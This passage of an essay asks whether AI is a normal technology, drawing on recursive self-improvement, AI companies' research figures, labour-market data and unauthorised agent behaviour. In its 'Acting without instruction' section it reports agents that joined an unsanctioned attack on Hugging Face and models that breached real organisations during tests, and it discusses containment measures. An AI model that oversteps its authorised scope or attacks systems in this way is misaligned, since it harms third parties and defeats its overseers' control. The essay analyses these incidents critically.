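| 1.5 (slows down) | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |

In the first row, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That is impossible, so something the equation omits would stop the process, but efficiency could rise enormously before then.

It is unclear whether AI meets the condition. A ratio of λ to β above 1 means acceleration. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for this ratio. Their central figure, 1.2, is only just above 1, and the range extends well to both sides of that threshold.

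The need for chips to run experiments makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose that AI's work has an exponent of 0.4 in research effort and the supply of chips accounts for the rest. Doubling AI's work with the same chips then raises total effort by a factor of only 2^0.4, or 1.32. If β is 0.5, the difficulty rises by a factor of 1.41 and progress slows, although the same β gave acceleration in the table. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace chips, using data from four AI companies. They found that it can replace them fairly easily in one version of their model, but that the two have to increase together in the version that allows for the growing size of experiments.

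As long as research needs people, they also limit how fast it can go. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI instantly does 80% of it, 60% of the original time remains and research goes about 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI instantly did 90% of all the work, research could go at most ten times as fast until someone automated the rest.

### The companies' own figures

AI companies have published figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined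 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities.

Anthropic and OpenAI reported all of these figures themselves, and both benefit from seeming to be ahead. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude contributed. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In an outside test for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

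If a self-sustaining loop has begun, AI should be improving faster and faster. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of capability. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, and by about 16 a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That isn't a take-off, but it isn't strong evidence against one either, because Claude led hardly any of Anthropic's research until well into 2026.

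AI already contributes a great deal of research effort, but people remain necessary, and it is uncertain whether the equation's main condition holds. On this evidence, acceleration is a serious possibility, but Alexander is wrong to treat it as the default. Hospitals' slow adoption of software is not a good reason to leave it out of a forecast.

### Replacing labour in general

Earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, and people moved to others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to continue. Once a machine can do a task cheaply, the price of that task falls, and people earn their living from whatever machines still can't do. Before the industrial revolution most work was manual, and factory workers now spend much of their time supervising machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to likewise consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking their work. They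 also cite Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who inspect brakes, secure loads and deal with customers in addition to driving.

Strong AGI would break this pattern, because it could learn the new tasks too. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour until software does the same work for $2. She moves to a customer service job that pays $25. If the software can learn customer service within a week, she will have to accept close to $2, unless customers will pay extra for a human. She might still find work, but not necessarily at a wage she can live on.

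*AI is Not Normal Technology* discusses the idea that people will spend more on services whose value depends on who provides them, but doubts that this will be enough. It says that television and film now earn at least twenty times as much as theatre, although many people once expected to see their entertainers in person. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

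Labour-market evidence from 2026 supports the view that AI changes work task by task. Thompson points to unemployment below 5% and to rising employment and wages even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement in their August 2026 update on American employment, but they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

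The gap for young workers is large enough to take seriously, and it is what one would expect if AI were taking over the simple tasks that firms used to give beginners. Other causes, such as a hiring slump in technology companies, may have contributed. The gap isn't yet a sign that AI is replacing workers in general. For that, older workers would have to be doing worse too, and young people who couldn't find work as programmers would have to be unable to find work in other occupations. The figures also don't show what would happen if AI could do most jobs from start to finish, because it can't yet.

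### Acting without instruction

Some AI agents have done things that resemble pursuing a goal, which electric motors and copiers never did. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had joined an attack on Hugging Face that was not part of the test. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations.

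People had told the agents to practise hacking, but nobody had told them to attack these targets. The incidents therefore mark a difference from earlier technologies, but they are not evidence that AI systems act without any prompting from people. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat them as failures of control and fix them with familiar methods: giving each system access only to what it needs, monitoring it, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a limit. They think human approval of every action would be too slow. Their proposals are sensible, but it is a bad sign that two leading AI companies failed to contain their own models during tests.

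They also predict that companies will avoid poorly controlled AI because it makes too many errors to be profitable. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This fits the prediction. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that companies in a race have a reason to accept some errors to move faster, and that a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

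### What to watch for

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI still follows the usual pattern: whether its progress remains predictable, whether it improves itself without human oversight, whether audits reduce harm, whether chips and energy still limit it, and whether labour markets and laws can adapt within years. The first is the least useful, because *AI 2027* also predicts continuous progress. The table gives more specific observations for the years to 2030, and its thresholds are rough judgements.

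| Observation | Favours a normal technology | Favours a break with precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress as AI does more of the research | Epoch's index keeps rising by about 15 points a year | The yearly rise doubles without a matching increase in chips |
| Quality of AI's research | People still choose the questions and reject many results | Outside experts regularly accept work that AI did from start to finish |
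| Learning an unfamiliar job | Each industry needs years of its own development | One system learns the job in weeks from the training a new employee would get |
| Workers whose tasks AI takes over | Most find other work at similar pay | Pay and employment fall at all ages, including in the jobs people move to |
| Use in hospitals and courts | New abilities take ten years or more to become routine | They become routine within two or three years |
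| Unauthorised actions by AI agents | They become rarer for each hour of use as controls improve | They continue or grow despite strict controls |

The rows could support different views. AI might accelerate its own research while hospitals kept changing slowly, in which case the electricity comparison would hold for medicine but not for AI itself. Higher benchmark scores are expected under both views, so they would not help us choose between them. Another record number of chatbot users would not help either.

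Outsiders also can't fill in the first two rows by themselves. The companies know how much of their research AI does and which models they haven't released, and a sudden acceleration could begin months before anyone else could see it. The Asterisk statement agrees that such an acceleration would be dangerous if it happened in secret, and calls on AI companies to report their latest capabilities and safety incidents to the public.
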